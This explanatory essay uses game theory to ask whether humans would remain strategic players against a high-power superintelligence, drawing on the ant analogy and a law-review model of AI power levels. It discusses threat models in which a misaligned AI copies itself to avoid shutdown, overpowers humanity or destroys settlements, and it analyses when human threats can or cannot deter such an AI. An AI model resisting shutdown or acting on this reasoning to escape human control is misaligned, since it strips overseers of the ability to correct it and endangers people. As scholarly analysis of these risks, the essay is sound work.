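# When humans stop being strategic players: game theory and single-agent optimization under extreme power asymmetry

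## Games, single-agent choices and the comparison with ants

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions in which the best choice depends on what others choose. Economists use it to study auctions and price wars, political scientists to study arms races, and biologists to study contests between animals. Some writers on artificial intelligence apply it to a possible future conflict between people and a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any person or organization at nearly every task. Others doubt that it would apply. If people could do little to affect such a system, it would have no more reason to think about their next move than a road crew has to think about an ant colony's. Any harm to people would then result from the system's ordinary planning rather than from a contest with them.

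Judging that view requires knowing what a game is and how it differs from a choice one agent makes alone.

### Payoffs, best responses and equilibrium

A *game* is a situation in which at least two agents choose and each one's payoff can depend on the others' choices. An agent is anything that picks actions in pursuit of goals, such as a person, a firm or an AI. A *payoff* is a number that measures how well an outcome meets the agent's own goals, and it need not be money. The social theorist Jon Elster warns in the textbook chapter *Strategic Interaction* that when the cash reward and the psychological reward differ, only the psychological one counts.

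Suppose a supermarket and a small bakery share a street. Each must decide whether to fill its weekend counter with bread or cakes without knowing the other's choice. In each cell of the table, the supermarket's payoff comes first and the bakery's second.

| | Bakery sells bread | Bakery sells cakes |
|---|---|---|
| **Supermarket sells bread** | 8, 1 | 10, 4 |
| **Supermarket sells cakes** | 5, 5 | 4, 2 |

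A *best response* is the action that gives an agent its highest payoff, given what the others do. If the supermarket sells bread, the bakery gets 4 from cakes and 1 from bread, so cakes are its best response. If the supermarket sells cakes, the bakery gets 5 from bread and 2 from cakes, so bread is its best response. The baker therefore cannot choose well without predicting what the supermarket will do.

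The supermarket's manager has an easier choice. If the bakery sells bread, the supermarket's payoff is 8 from bread and 5 from cakes. If the bakery sells cakes, it is 10 from bread and 4 from cakes. Selling bread is therefore the supermarket's *dominant action*, meaning that it is a best response whatever the other players do.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of actions in which each agent's action is a best response to the others' actions, so no agent gains by changing its action alone. The only equilibrium in this game is for the supermarket to sell bread and the bakery to sell cakes. The baker can reach it by reasoning that the supermarket will sell bread whatever the bakery does. Other games have more than one equilibrium. In Elster's example, if everyone else drives on the left, my best response is to drive on the left too, and the same goes for the right. In still other games,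 such as a penalty kick in football, the only equilibrium has the players choosing at random, since a kicker whom the goalkeeper can predict will usually lose.

A *strategic player* is an agent whose possible choices another agent must reason about to choose well. The supermarket is a strategic player from the bakery's point of view. The supermarket earns 10 if the bakery sells cakes and 8 if it doesn't, but its own best choice is the same either way, so it doesn't need to treat the bakery as a strategic player. Elster says of someone with such a dominant strategy: "Her outcome may depend on what others do, but her choice does not."

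### Choosing against the weather

A person deciding whether to carry an umbrella faces a similar table, but each cell holds only one number because the weather has no goals and therefore no payoff.

| | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| **Carry the umbrella** | 6 | 8 |
| **Leave it at home** | 0 | 10 |

If a forecast gives a probability of rain, *p*, the usual method is to compare expected payoffs, which are averages weighted by probability. Carrying the umbrella has an expected payoff of 6*p* + 8(1 − *p*), or 8 − 2*p*, and leaving it at home has one of 10(1 − *p*), or 10 − 10*p*. The two are equal when *p* is one quarter, and carrying the umbrella is better when *p* is higher.

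Mathematicians call this a game against nature, though it is not a game by the definition above, since only one agent is choosing. The mathematician John Milnor studied such problems at RAND, the American research institute. His *Games Against Nature* (1951) sets out conditions, or axioms, that a sensible criterion for choosing should meet, and checks which criteria meet them. Choosing is hardest when nobody has a value for the probability *p*.

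Several criteria for that case are still standard, and TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) set out three of them. Under Abraham Wald's pessimistic criterion, a person chooses the action whose worst outcome is least bad. This favours the umbrella, whose worst payoff is 6, against 0 without it. Leonid Hurwicz proposed weighting the best outcome by a "coefficient of optimism" between 0 and 1, and the worst outcome by the remainder. With these numbers, a person needs a coefficient above three quarters before leaving the umbrella at home. Leonard Savage's criterion minimises the largest regret, where regret is the gap between the payoff received and the best payoff available in the weather that occurred. Carrying the umbrella on a dry day gives a regret of 2, and going without it in the rain gives a regret of 6, so this criterion also favours the umbrella. The Delft slides recommend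 Savage's criterion for elected officials, who may have to justify a decision afterwards.

These criteria can lead to different choices, but a person can apply any of them without attributing goals or expectations to the weather. In the game on the shopping street, the baker predicts what the supermarket will do by considering its manager's goals. On the road, the reasoning is circular because my choice of side depends on what I expect other drivers to do, and theirs depends on what they expect me to do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of actions at which everyone's expectations about everyone else are correct.

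Social scientists have older terms for this contrast, *parametric* and *strategic* choice. In a parametric choice, the agent treats its surroundings as a set of given quantities, some perhaps uncertain. In a strategic choice, the agent takes into account that others are also making choices and have expectations about the agent itself. Elster applies the distinction to biology in *Ulysses and the Sirens*. A species may be adapting to a climate that its own evolution does not alter, which is a parametric environment, or to other species that are themselves evolving in response. He calls the second environment strategic "or quasi-strategic" because he holds that only humans are capable of strategic behaviour in the full sense. A predator and its prey can keep shaping each other's evolution without either having a theory of what the other will do.

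Parametric surroundings can include people. A shopper who buys a pint of milk takes the price as given, although managers set it and the purchases of thousands of other shoppers affect it. The shopper would learn nothing useful by working out what any of them is thinking. The shopper's choice is an example of *single-agent optimization*, in which an agent picks the action with the highest expected payoff and treats everything else, including other people, as part of the surroundings.

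A choice can therefore fail to be strategic for two reasons. In the umbrella case, there is no second agent, since the weather matters a great deal to the decision but is not a player. The supermarket does face a second agent, with goals and a mind, but that agent's decision makes no difference to which action is best for the supermarket. When people say that humanity would not be a player in a superintelligence's choices, they mean something like the supermarket case. People would still have goals and make plans, but their decisions would not change which action is best for the superintelligence.

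### The ants

Writers usually explain the idea by comparing humans to ants, a comparison older than AI. In H. G. Wells's 1898 novel *The War of the Worlds*, an artilleryman tells the narrator that the Martian invasion "never was a war", any more than there is war between men and ants. Ants build their cities and have their own wars and revolutions, he says, until men want them out of the way, and then they go. He says humans have killed only one Martian, and that was an accident. However, he does not think the Martians are indifferent to people, because he believes they want humans for food.

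The modern version of the comparison, which involves a construction project, goes back at least to the physicist Stephen Hawking. In a public question-and-answer session on Reddit, a teacher asked him what to tell students about AI. Hawking answered that the risk lies in competence, not malice. UPI (2015) reported his answers on 8 October 2015. In the text that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, he asks the reader to imagine being in charge of a hydroelectric project, with an anthill in the region to be flooded: "too bad for the ants." He kept the passage for his last book, and the World Economic Forum's *These were Stephen Hawking's last bold predictions on AI, superhumans, and aliens* (2018) includes it in an extract.

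The writer and neuroscientist Sam Harris made the same comparison the following June in a TED talk, *Can we build AI without losing control over it?* (Harris, 2016), with a building in place of the dam. According to the Digitalcast transcript, he also said that people do not hate ants and sometimes take pains to step over them on the sidewalk, a detail most retellings drop. He said people destroy ants only when the ants' presence seriously conflicts with something people want.

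The road-building version of the ant comparison comes from Elon Musk, in Chris Paine's documentary *Do You Trust This Computer?* *Elon Musk Is Railing Against AI Again* (Ducharme, 2018) reported that Musk was promoting the film in April 2018. Musk says in the film that an AI with a goal would destroy humanity as a matter of course if humanity happened to be in the way. Live Science's *Elon Musk Worries That AI Research Will Create an 'Immortal Dictator'* quotes the rest of his remark: "We don't hate ants, we're just building a road."

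The physicist Max Tegmark also tells the dam story. In Scientific American's *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover*, he uses a term from AI research to explain its moral, saying that the builder's goals were not aligned with the ants'. A *misaligned* AI is likewise one whose goals give no weight, or the wrong weight, to what people want.

Hawking, Harris and Musk were all making a point about motive, correcting the popular mistake, familiar from films, that machines would come to hate their makers. The claim that bears on game theory comes from Wells's soldier, who goes further and says that a conflict so lopsided is not a conflict between two sides at all.

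### Three levels of AI power

The clearest scholarly statement of that further claim is a 2026 law review article, *AI Rights for Human Safety*, by Peter Salib, a legal scholar at the University of Houston, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong. They ask whether giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue could make violent conflict with people less likely. They hold that an AI poses a strategic threat to humanity only if it has goals that conflict with people's, can reason strategically, and has a certain amount of power.

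Strategic reasoning here means the ability to anticipate other agents' decisions and use those predictions in planning. An AI without this ability would not foresee that its owners have a motive to switch it off, so they might easily manage to do so. An AI that could reason strategically might take precautions beforehand, such as spreading copies of itself across the internet.

Power is where the argument about ants comes in. Salib and Goldstein sort AI systems into three levels.

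*Low-power* systems are those that people can reliably control, however badly the systems' goals conflict with human goals. The paper's example is GPT-4, which OpenAI could turn off at once and has since retired.

*Moderate-power* systems have roughly human capabilities, within a wide margin. Such a system has some chance of escaping human control, but an all-out conflict could also go badly for it, so deciding how to deal with people is hard. Most of the article concerns this level because it is the one where law can change the outcome. Salib and Goldstein argue that under present law, humans and moderate-power AIs would find themselves in a prisoner's dilemma, where attacking is each side's dominant action although both would do better at peace.

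*High-power* systems could reliably overpower humanity if they chose to. An AI that thought at trillions of times human speed might be one. Salib and Goldstein write that such systems "may not meaningfully enter into strategic competition with humanity", because they may need nothing from people and may run no risk in attacking them.

Neither reason depends on the system's intelligence. A high-power AI could presumably predict people better than they predict each other, but it would have no need to change its plans in response to those predictions. An AI of moderate power, by contrast, has to consider whether its owners are about to shut it down, because they might succeed.

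Salib and Goldstein define this top level strictly. An AI reaches it only if it is certain to win and would lose little by fighting, counting both what the fighting destroys and what people might wreck out of spite once they saw that they were losing. They picture an AI that can invent and build deadly weapons at almost no expense, which leave the world's resources intact and act too quickly for anyone to respond. They think even a superintelligence might fall short of this level, since it might still find people worth trading with. But an arbitrarily powerful AI would have no incentive to cooperate, and no legal reform would create one. If the first AIs that people consider for rights turn out to be high-power ones, they write, "We are dead either way."

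They say little else about the high-power case. They don't dispute that it is possible, but they set it aside because law could do nothing there.

### The argument in four premises

The comparison with ants and the remarks about high-power systems both compress a chain of reasoning. Spelled out, it has four premises:

1. Human actions barely affect the superintelligence's payoffs.
2. So its best action is the same whatever humans do.
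3. So its choice is single-agent optimization.
4. Optimization by an agent indifferent to people destroys what they need.

The superintelligence's payoff is *u*(*a*, *h*) when it takes action *a* and people take action *h*, which can be anything they might do, singly or together, such as fighting, hiding, pleading, sabotaging a power station or offering to work. Premise 1 is that, for some fixed *a*, *u*(*a*, *h*) hardly changes as *h* varies. Salib and Goldstein's two reasons support this premise. People could raise the payoff by giving the superintelligence something it needs, or lower it by doing damage, but a high-power system has little to gain from people and little to fear from them.

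Premise 2 is that there is an action, *a*\*, that gives the highest value of *u*(*a*, *h*) for every *h*. In game theory terms, the superintelligence has a dominant action, as the supermarket did in the bread example.

Premise 3 takes the argument outside game theory. If *a*\* is best whatever people do, the superintelligence can find it without working out what people will choose or what they expect it to choose. It can treat them as the shopper treats the price of milk. People are then not strategic players, so game theory's tools for dealing with such players, such as threats, promises and bargains, do not apply.

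The first three premises do not imply that anyone gets hurt. Premise 4 introduces the harm by assuming that the superintelligence's goals give no weight to what happens to people. People need land, water, energy and a narrow range of temperatures. An agent that wants some of these for another purpose, and sees no downside to taking them, will take them, as the builders of Hawking's dam flood the valley.

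Premise 1 is a claim about how wide the gap in power could become. Even if we grant it, the other three premises still need testing. Premises 2 and 3 are inferences, each beginning with "so", and an inference can fail even when its starting point is true. Premise 4 is a general claim about what indifferent optimizers do, and it could be true of only some of them.

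## Affecting a payoff and affecting a choice

Premise 2 says that if people barely affect how well a superintelligence does, its best action must be the same whatever they do. In everyday decisions, though, a small change in payoffs can alter a choice when a much larger one doesn't. A traveller choosing between two almost identical flights may switch over a difference of one pound. If the government then puts a tax of a hundred pounds on every flight, a traveller who has to fly will pay it and take the same flight as before. The pound changed the decision because it applied to only one of two nearly equal options, while the tax raised the price of both by the same amount.

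To test premise 2, we need to measure how much people can change the superintelligence's payoffs and how much those payoffs differ between its options.

### Influence and margin

*Payoff influence*, written *I*, is the most that people can change the superintelligence's payoff while its own action stays fixed. To find it, take one action and compare the payoff when people behave in the way that suits the superintelligence best with the payoff when they behave in the way that suits it worst. Do the same for every other action. The largest gap is *I*:

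*I* = the maximum, over all *a*, *h* and *h*′, of |*u*(*a*, *h*) − *u*(*a*, *h*′)|

Game theorists use a closely related measure. In *Lipschitz Games*, Azrieli and Shmaya (2011) measure the most that any player's payoff can change when a single opponent switches strategy, whereas *I* covers everything people could do together.

The *margin*, written *D*, is the difference in payoff between the superintelligence's best action and its second-best. It depends on what people do, so we measure it for a fixed human behaviour *h*₀, such as people carrying on as usual. We write *a*\* for the best action given *h*₀.

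A short derivation from the definitions connects the two quantities. The derivation does not come from a source and its numbers are made up, although some published results use the same arithmetic.

Take any rival action *a*. Against *h*₀, *a*\* beats it by at least *D*:

*u*(*a*\*, *h*₀) − *u*(*a*, *h*₀) ≥ *D*

Now suppose people switch from *h*₀ to some other behaviour *h*. The payoff from *a*\* can fall by at most *I*, and the payoff from the rival can rise by at most *I*:

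*u*(*a*\*, *h*) ≥ *u*(*a*\*, *h*₀) − *I*

*u*(*a*, *h*) ≤ *u*(*a*, *h*₀) + *I*

Subtracting the last line from the one above it gives

*u*(*a*\*, *h*) − *u*(*a*, *h*) ≥ *D* − 2*I*

So the payoff from *a*\* still exceeds the payoff from any other action by at least *D* − 2*I*, whatever people do. If 2*I* is less than *D*, *a*\* is a dominant action, and the best choice doesn't depend on how people act.

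The influence counts twice because people can lower the payoff of one option and raise the payoff of the other. Suppose the superintelligence can build a dam in the north, for a payoff of 105, or in the south, for 100. People can sabotage the northern dam, which lowers its payoff by 3, or help with the southern one, which raises its payoff by 3, and nothing else they do affects either payoff. Here *D* is 5 and *I* is 3. Sabotage alone leaves the north ahead by 102 to 100, and help alone leaves it ahead by 105 to 103. If people would sabotage the northern dam and help with the southern one, the south is ahead by 103 to 102. If the northern dam's original payoff were 107, *D* would be 7 and the north would stay ahead by *D* − 2*I* = 1.

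Azrieli and Shmaya use the same chain of inequalities to show that if every opponent's influence is small enough, the players can settle on actions from which nobody could gain more than a small amount by switching. The arithmetic also appears in machine learning, where a program estimates how much each action is worth and picks the one with the highest estimate. A lemma in *A Statistical Analysis of Polyak-Ruppert Averaged Q-learning* (2021) shows that if every estimate is wrong by less than half the gap between the best action and the second-best, the program still picks the best action. Human interference can likewise change every action's payoff a little without changing which action has the highest payoff.

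### Threats and promises

The derivation treats *h* as a single thing that people do, so it might seem to miss that people can react to what the superintelligence does. They could punish one action and reward another, which is how threats and promises work.

The bound covers this too. Let *h* be a plan, meaning a rule that gives people's response to each action they might see. If the superintelligence takes action *a*, people make the response the plan lists for *a*, which they could have made anyway. So with the action fixed, changing the plan changes the payoff by at most *I*, and each line of the derivation still holds. In the dam example, "sabotage the north if it builds there, help the south if it builds there" combines a threat with a promise, and together they are worth 2*I*.

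So when 2*I* is less than *D*, no threat or promise can change the superintelligence's choice. Being more determined to carry out a threat makes it easier to believe, but doesn't increase the damage it would do.

This result depends on counting all the damage, including later damage. Weak agents sometimes have large effects. One person with bolt cutters can black out a town, and a warning to the right person can wreck a plan that took years. *I* has to include such cases, so people's physical weakness does not by itself show that *I* is small.

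### A small influence that decides the matter

Suppose now that a superintelligence wants to build something where a human settlement stands. It can build over the settlement or around it.

| | People do not oppose | People oppose |
|---|---|---|
| **Build over the settlement** | 1,000,000 | 999,998 |
| **Build around it** | 999,999 | 999,999 |

People can change the payoff by at most 2, or about two parts in a million, but they can still change which action is best. If they don't oppose the project, the best action is to build over their homes, and if they do, the best action is to build around them. Neither action is dominant, so the superintelligence has to form a view about what people will do. If *p* is the probability that people will oppose the project, building over the settlement has an expected payoff of 1,000,000 − 2*p*, so the superintelligence should build around the settlement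 whenever *p* is above one half.

The bound fails here because the margin is only 1, while 2*I* is 4. Premise 2 does not follow from small influence alone.

People affect the payoff by only two parts in a million, but the million has no bearing on the choice. If we subtract 999,998 from every payoff in the table, building over the settlement pays 2 or 0 and building around it pays 1. People's influence is now the whole of the payoff, yet the best action in each column is the same as before. *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets* (Tewolde, 2021) gives the general rule that multiplying all of a player's payoffs by the same positive number, or adding a constant to them, never changes that player's best responses. "Barely affects" therefore means nothing until we say what we are comparing the effect with. To predict a choice, we should compare it with the margin.

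Small influence does guarantee something weaker. Setting *D* to zero in the derivation shows that if the superintelligence picks its best action against *h*₀ and then ignores people, it never loses more than 2*I*. In the settlement example, it could lose at most 1 by building over the homes without considering the residents. An agent that needed a lot of effort to predict people might reasonably not bother. But a superintelligence could probably do it with little effort, and in that case even a tiny gain is a reason to do it. The difference of 1, though negligible to the superintelligence, also determines whether the residents keep their homes.

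An agent with many options nearly always has near-ties. This weakens a second reply, that the example depends on a near-tie and near-ties are rare. The reply would be good if the superintelligence had only two crude options. But it could also move the building a metre to the left, start a day later, or choose at random between two plans, and its second-best action would then be almost as good as its best. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026), a technical paper on planning with imperfect predictions, makes this point about its own version of the margin. If an agent may mix a good policy with a slightly worse one, it can make the gap between best and second-best arbitrarily small. A margin is therefore meaningful only over a set of options that excludes such small variations.

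Random mixtures can be ignored, because a mixture's expected payoff is an average and can't be higher than that of the best option in it. Small adjustments need more care, because taken literally they would bring *D* close to zero and make the bound useless.

We can avoid this problem by sorting the actions into those that destroy the settlement and those that spare it, and measuring the margin between the best action of each kind. By the same derivation as before, if the best destructive action's payoff exceeds the best sparing action's by more than 2*I* against one human behaviour, it exceeds every sparing action's payoff against every other behaviour too. People might still affect which wall goes up first, or in which month, but they can't affect whether the settlement survives. The argument about ants depends on this margin. Its size for a superintelligence, meaning how much it would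 actually lose by sparing people, is a factual question that can't be settled by algebra.

### A large influence that decides nothing

The opposite case is also possible. Suppose people run the power stations that supply the superintelligence, a strike would cost it 500,000 whatever it builds, and going around the settlement is now expensive.

| | No strike | Strike |
|---|---|---|
| **Build over the settlement** | 1,000,000 | 500,000 |
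| **Build around it** | 900,000 | 400,000 |

People can halve the superintelligence's payoff, but building over the settlement is better by 100,000 in both columns, so it is dominant even though *I* is five times that margin. Having 2*I* below *D* is therefore sufficient for an action to be dominant, but not necessary.

The payoff here has the form *u*(*a*, *h*) = *f*(*a*) + *g*(*h*). One part depends only on what the superintelligence does and the other only on what people do. When we compare two actions, *g*(*h*) appears on both sides and cancels:

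*u*(*a*, *h*) − *u*(*a*′, *h*) = *f*(*a*) − *f*(*a*′)

Tewolde illustrates the same idea with money. If a player receives an extra ten dollars whenever the opponent picks his third strategy, the player's best responses stay the same. Other mathematicians have split games into components, one of which they call nonstrategic. *Decomposition of games* (2019) defines it as the component in which a player's payoff depends on what others do and not on the player's own strategy. *Flows and Decompositions of Games* (2010) shows that this component doesn't affect which combinations of actions are equilibria, though it does affect how well the players do there. A superintelligence facing such a strike is in the same position as the supermarket that sells bread whatever the bakery does.

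Azrieli and Shmaya mention an alternative version of their constant that measures how much an opponent can change the *difference* between two of a player's payoffs. This measure is sharper than *I* and works for both tables. Applied to everything people could do, it is zero in the strike example, where the difference is always 100,000, and 2 in the settlement example, where the difference moves from +1 to −1. It can never be more than 2*I*. If it is smaller than *D*, the best action is dominant.

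### Making the damage conditional

The strikers could change the outcome by striking only if the superintelligence builds over the settlement. Building over it would then yield a payoff of 500,000, while building around it, with no strike, would yield 900,000. Building around the settlement would become the best action, even though the strike does no more damage than before.

Social psychologists drew this distinction long ago. Callahan (1973), in *Conditions Affecting Attempts to Convert Fate Control to Behavior Control*, explains it using terms from John Thibaut and Harold Kelley. One person has *fate control* over another if they can affect the other's outcomes regardless of what the other does, as parents can with a newborn. They have *behaviour control* if they can vary their own conduct to make it worthwhile for the other person to change what they do. In Callahan's illustration, one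 person decides whether another receives 5 or 0, and the recipient's choices make no difference. If the first person starts giving 5 only after one of those choices, and the recipient notices, fate control has become behaviour control. Parents do this when they reward an older child for some things and not others.

The strike must therefore depend on what the superintelligence does, and the superintelligence must expect it to. The economist Roger Myerson argues in *Problems of Credible Strategic Conditionality in Deterrence* (2018) that a threat's deterrent value is proportional to the probability of punishment after bad behaviour minus the probability of punishment after good behaviour. Going around the settlement costs the superintelligence 100,000 and a strike costs it 500,000, so the threat works only if destroying the settlement raises the chance of a strike by more than 20 percentage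 points. If the superintelligence puts that chance at 90% when it destroys the settlement and 80% when it doesn't, it will destroy the settlement. People who seem likely to fight whatever happens give it no reason to treat them better.

Committing in advance is not enough either. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, describes a simple game in which one side wants to deter the other from moving away from the status quo. Committing to a single action only lets the deterring side move first, which doesn't help in this game. It has to commit to a conditional choice, with one action if the other side stays put and another if it moves.

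When conditional commitments work, they can cost very little. In *K-Implementation*, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011) study an outsider who can't change the rules of a game but can promise payments that depend on what the players do. In their example, two agents each choose between a fast service and a slow one. An agent alone on the fast service gets 6, an agent alone on the slow one gets 4, and if they share a service, each gets half its value. The outsider wants them to use different services. It promises the first agent 10 if both choose the fast service, and the second agent 10 if both choose the slow one. The fast service is now dominant for the first agent and the slow one for the second, so they choose different services and the outsider pays nothing.

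Monderer and Tennenholtz assume that the outsider can see what the players do and that the players believe the outsider will pay. Both assumptions might fail when the outsider is humanity and the player is a superintelligence. People might notice its actions too late, or be unable to respond when they do notice. Schelling remarks that the best defence against a threat is to carry out the act before anyone makes the threat.

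A threat is harder to believe when carrying it out would also hurt the people making it. In Schelling's typical case, the threatener would have no incentive to carry out the threat, either before or after the event. Once the settlement has gone, a strike won't bring it back, and the strikers lose their wages. *Popular information*, a Nobel Prize page on Schelling's work, credits the economist Reinhard Selten with later formalizing these ideas. Selten's test is whether carrying out the threat would be the threatener's best choice when the time came. Myerson adds that weaker countries tend to have more trouble convincing others of their resolve, because fighting is more dangerous for them.

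Some conditional responses pass Selten's test without any special commitment. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models people who live under a superintelligence too strong for sanctions to work, so punishing it would only hurt them. But they can leave if a rival superintelligence exists. In the model, people would rather put up with a modest level of theft, called skimming, than flee, but would rather flee than have everything taken. Their threat to leave is credible because they would carry it out for their own benefit. They want to leave exactly when the superintelligence would want them to stay, so it has to weigh the income from skimming against a larger haul that would drive them away.

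Desperation can have a similar effect. People whose homes are about to disappear have little to lose by resisting, but they would have good reason to keep the peace if their homes were spared. Their resistance would therefore be conditional on the threat to their homes, even if no one had planned it that way. Whether it would be large enough to matter again depends on *I* and *D*.

### Strategic relevance

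The tables above are small enough to check cell by cell. For larger problems, computer scientists have a graphical test for whether one decision has to be known before another can be made well. Daphne Koller and Brian Milch introduced it in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* (2001) and published a journal version under the same title in 2003. They wanted to break large games into small pieces that a computer could solve separately, so they needed to know which decisions could safely be ignored.

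A *multi-agent influence diagram* represents a situation as nodes joined by arrows. Rectangles are decisions, ovals are chance events and diamonds are payoffs. An arrow from a node into a payoff means that the payoff depends on that node. An arrow from a node into a decision means that the agent knows that node's value when deciding. Each decision has a *decision rule*, which gives the agent's action for each thing it might have observed.

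One decision *strategically relies* on another if changing the second's decision rule, with everything else held fixed, can make a best rule for the first no longer best. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) repeats this definition almost word for word.

In Koller and Milch's example, Alice wants a sea view from her planned patio, but her neighbour Bob's tree is in the way, so she considers poisoning it. Bob can't see whether she has done so, but he can see whether the tree is sick, and he can pay for a tree doctor. Alice's decision relies on Bob's, because the poison is less likely to work if he would call the doctor for a sick tree. Bob's decision does not rely on hers, because the tree's chances depend on how sick it is, which he can see without knowing whether she poisoned it.

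The graphical test finds such cases without numerical payoffs or probabilities. To check whether Alice's decision relies on Bob's, we add an imaginary node that represents the choice of Bob's decision rule and has an arrow into his decision. We then look for an open path from that node to any of Alice's payoffs downstream of her own decision, treating her action and whatever she observed before choosing it as known. If no path is open, her decision doesn't rely on his.

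In the settlement example, Build is the superintelligence's decision and Oppose is the people's. Both decisions have arrows into the superintelligence's payoff. If neither side sees the other's move first, nothing blocks the path from the imaginary node through Oppose to that payoff. Build may therefore rely on Oppose, and with the payoffs in the table it does.

The strike example gives a different diagram. Koller and Milch let an agent have several payoff nodes that add up, so we can give the superintelligence one for *f*, fed by Build, and one for *g*, fed by the decision to strike. Only the *f* node is downstream of Build, and no path leads to it from the strike. Build therefore doesn't rely on the strike, even if the strike reduced the superintelligence's payoff by 500 billion. If we add an arrow from Build to the strike, meaning that people see what the superintelligence does before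 they decide, the *g* node is also downstream of Build, and the strike has a path to it. This arrow is the only difference in the diagram between unconditional damage and a possible threat.

A superintelligence that acts first still has to predict people. If they can see its move and respond, its decision depends on how they will respond, while they need not know its decision rule because they can see what it did. If people moved first and the superintelligence saw their moves, it usually would not need to predict them. An exception is a card game from the same paper, in which one player sees only the other's bet and has to know how the other tends to bet to judge what the bet reveals about the card.

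Finding no path proves that the decision doesn't rely on the other one, but finding a path shows only that it might. As *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2023) restates the result, an open path guarantees reliance for some choice of payoffs and probabilities, which may not be the actual ones. For example, if building around the settlement had a payoff of 900,000 instead of 999,999, the diagram would look the same, but building over it would be dominant. The bound can settle cases like this one, where 2*I* is 4 and the margin is at least 99,998, so Build doesn't rely on Oppose.

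Ignoring irrelevant decisions can greatly reduce computation. Koller and Milch tested their method on a game in which the owners of plots along a road each decide what to build and care about the neighbouring plots. Each owner's decision relied only on the decisions for the plot across the road and the next plot to the south. With 34 plots, a full game tree would have had 3⁶⁸ end points, far too many for any computer to list. Their program found an equilibrium in about an hour and 21 minutes.

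*Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2021) extended the idea of relevance to chance events. In that wider sense, the probability of rain is relevant to the decision to carry an umbrella, although nobody decides whether it rains. So even where people are relevant to a superintelligence's choice, it might be able to treat them as it treats the weather, provided their responses are predictable enough.

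### What premise 1 has to claim

Premise 2 follows only if premise 1 compares people's influence with the margin between the superintelligence's best action and its best alternative. One version of premise 1 that works is that this margin is more than twice the most that people can change the payoff of any action. If the question is whether people come to harm, the alternative should be the best action that spares them.

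Because the condition covers "any action", people must be unable either to spoil the plan the superintelligence prefers or to make another plan much more attractive, for instance by offering help that it can get only if it leaves them alone. Responses that depend on what the superintelligence does also count as influence. If people can only affect all its options by the same amount, and can't make that amount conditional on what it does, they don't affect its choice, however large the amount is.

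The ants meet this condition easily. Nothing they do affects the road crew much, and moving a road is expensive. Accounts of superintelligence usually argue only that people's influence is small, not that the margin is large. Under Salib and Goldstein's definition of a high-power system, for example, people have little power to do damage. If people's influence were exactly zero, premise 2 would follow whatever the margin. If it is merely small, we also need to know the margin, and greater power does not necessarily increase it. A crew with shovels may have only one practical route, while a crew with tunnelling machines has several that are almost as good. A more capable agent might likewise find more ways to get nearly everything it wants while leaving people alone. Its margin could then shrink along with human influence, so a growing gap in power would not by itself bring premise 2 closer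 to being true.

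## Modelling people as reasoners, as reactions or as evidence

According to premise 3, if a superintelligence has one best action whatever people do, its choice is single-agent optimization. This is sound where premise 2 holds, because an agent with a dominant action can find it without thinking about anyone else. Premise 3 can also be defended without premise 2. Even if people's behaviour could change which action is best, a superintelligence might predict that behaviour so well that it could treat people as an engineer treats a river, predicting what they will do without needing to consider what they want.

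This defence relies on people being predictable rather than powerless, and neither implies the other. A pedestrian knows exactly where a tram will go and still waits for it to pass. What a gambler in another country will bet tonight is unknown to the pedestrian, but it doesn't affect when to cross the road. To judge the defence, we need a way to tell whether a choice depends on other agents' goals, regardless of how the chooser makes it.

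### What a strategic rule responds to

Researchers usually call behaviour strategic if it depends on beliefs about what others will do. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2020), in *A Formal Separation Between Strategic and Nonstrategic Behavior*, point out that this is hard to check, because a rule that never mentions beliefs may be equivalent to one that does. They instead examine what would make the behaviour change.

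Their definition applies to a *behavioural model*, a rule that takes any game and gives the probability of each of one agent's actions. The rule is *other responsive* if, in at least one game, changing only the other agents' payoffs changes these probabilities. It is *dominance responsive* if the probabilities always change when an action goes from being better than every alternative, whatever the others do, to being worse than some alternative, whatever the others do. A strategic rule has both properties, which means it depends to some extent on other agents' incentives and reflects at least minimal self-interest.

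Wright and Leyton-Brown then describe a large class of rules that can't be strategic. An *elementary* rule gives each outcome a single score, calculated from the agents' payoffs, and chooses using only those scores. This condition alone would exclude nothing, because one number can encode several payoffs, as 12.34 encodes 12 and 34. They therefore also require that either the score depends on only one agent's payoff, or for each agent there are two sets of payoffs that differ in that agent's payoff but get the same score.

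Their main theorem is that a dominance-responsive rule is strategic exactly when it is not elementary. To see why an elementary rule can't be strategic, suppose first that the score depends only on the agent's own payoff. Changing anyone else's payoffs then has no effect on the rule's behavior, so it isn't other responsive. Now suppose the score is the sum of both players' payoffs. Imagine a game in which Up always gives the agent 4 and the other player 1, while Down always gives the agent 1 and the other player 4, and a second game with the two actions swapped. Up is dominant in the first game and the worst choice in the second, but every outcome in both games scores 5. The rule therefore behaves the same way in both, so it isn't dominance responsive. The same construction works for any other score that meets the condition.

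Some rules for making decisions that depend on the weather are simple, including Wald's pessimistic rule and Savage's regret rule. In the settlement example, a superintelligence following Wald's rule would build around the homes, because its worst payoff would then be 999,999, compared with 999,998 for building over them. It would do so even if the residents were eager to move, because it would guard against the worst that people could do without considering whether they had any reason to do it.

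Another elementary rule selects an action that could lead to the highest total payoff for everyone. It responds to other people's payoffs, but it isn't strategic, because it can select the same action even after a complete reversal in which action is better for the agent. An AI might therefore react to human interests because it cares about them, without predicting what people will do. But if a misaligned AI gives people no weight, a change in what they want can change its behaviour only because it expects them to act differently.

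### Changing only what people want

A simple check on a single decision, based on Wright and Leyton-Brown's test, is to change only the human payoffs and see whether the superintelligence's best action changes.

In the settlement example, suppose that opposing the project would harm the residents more than losing their homes would. They won't oppose it, so the superintelligence should build over the homes. Now suppose that opposing the project would do them little harm and they would take pride in it whatever happened. They will oppose it, so the superintelligence should build around the homes. Its own payoffs are the same in both cases, so its best choice differs only because of what the residents want. They are strategic players in this decision, even though they affect its payoff by only two parts in a million.

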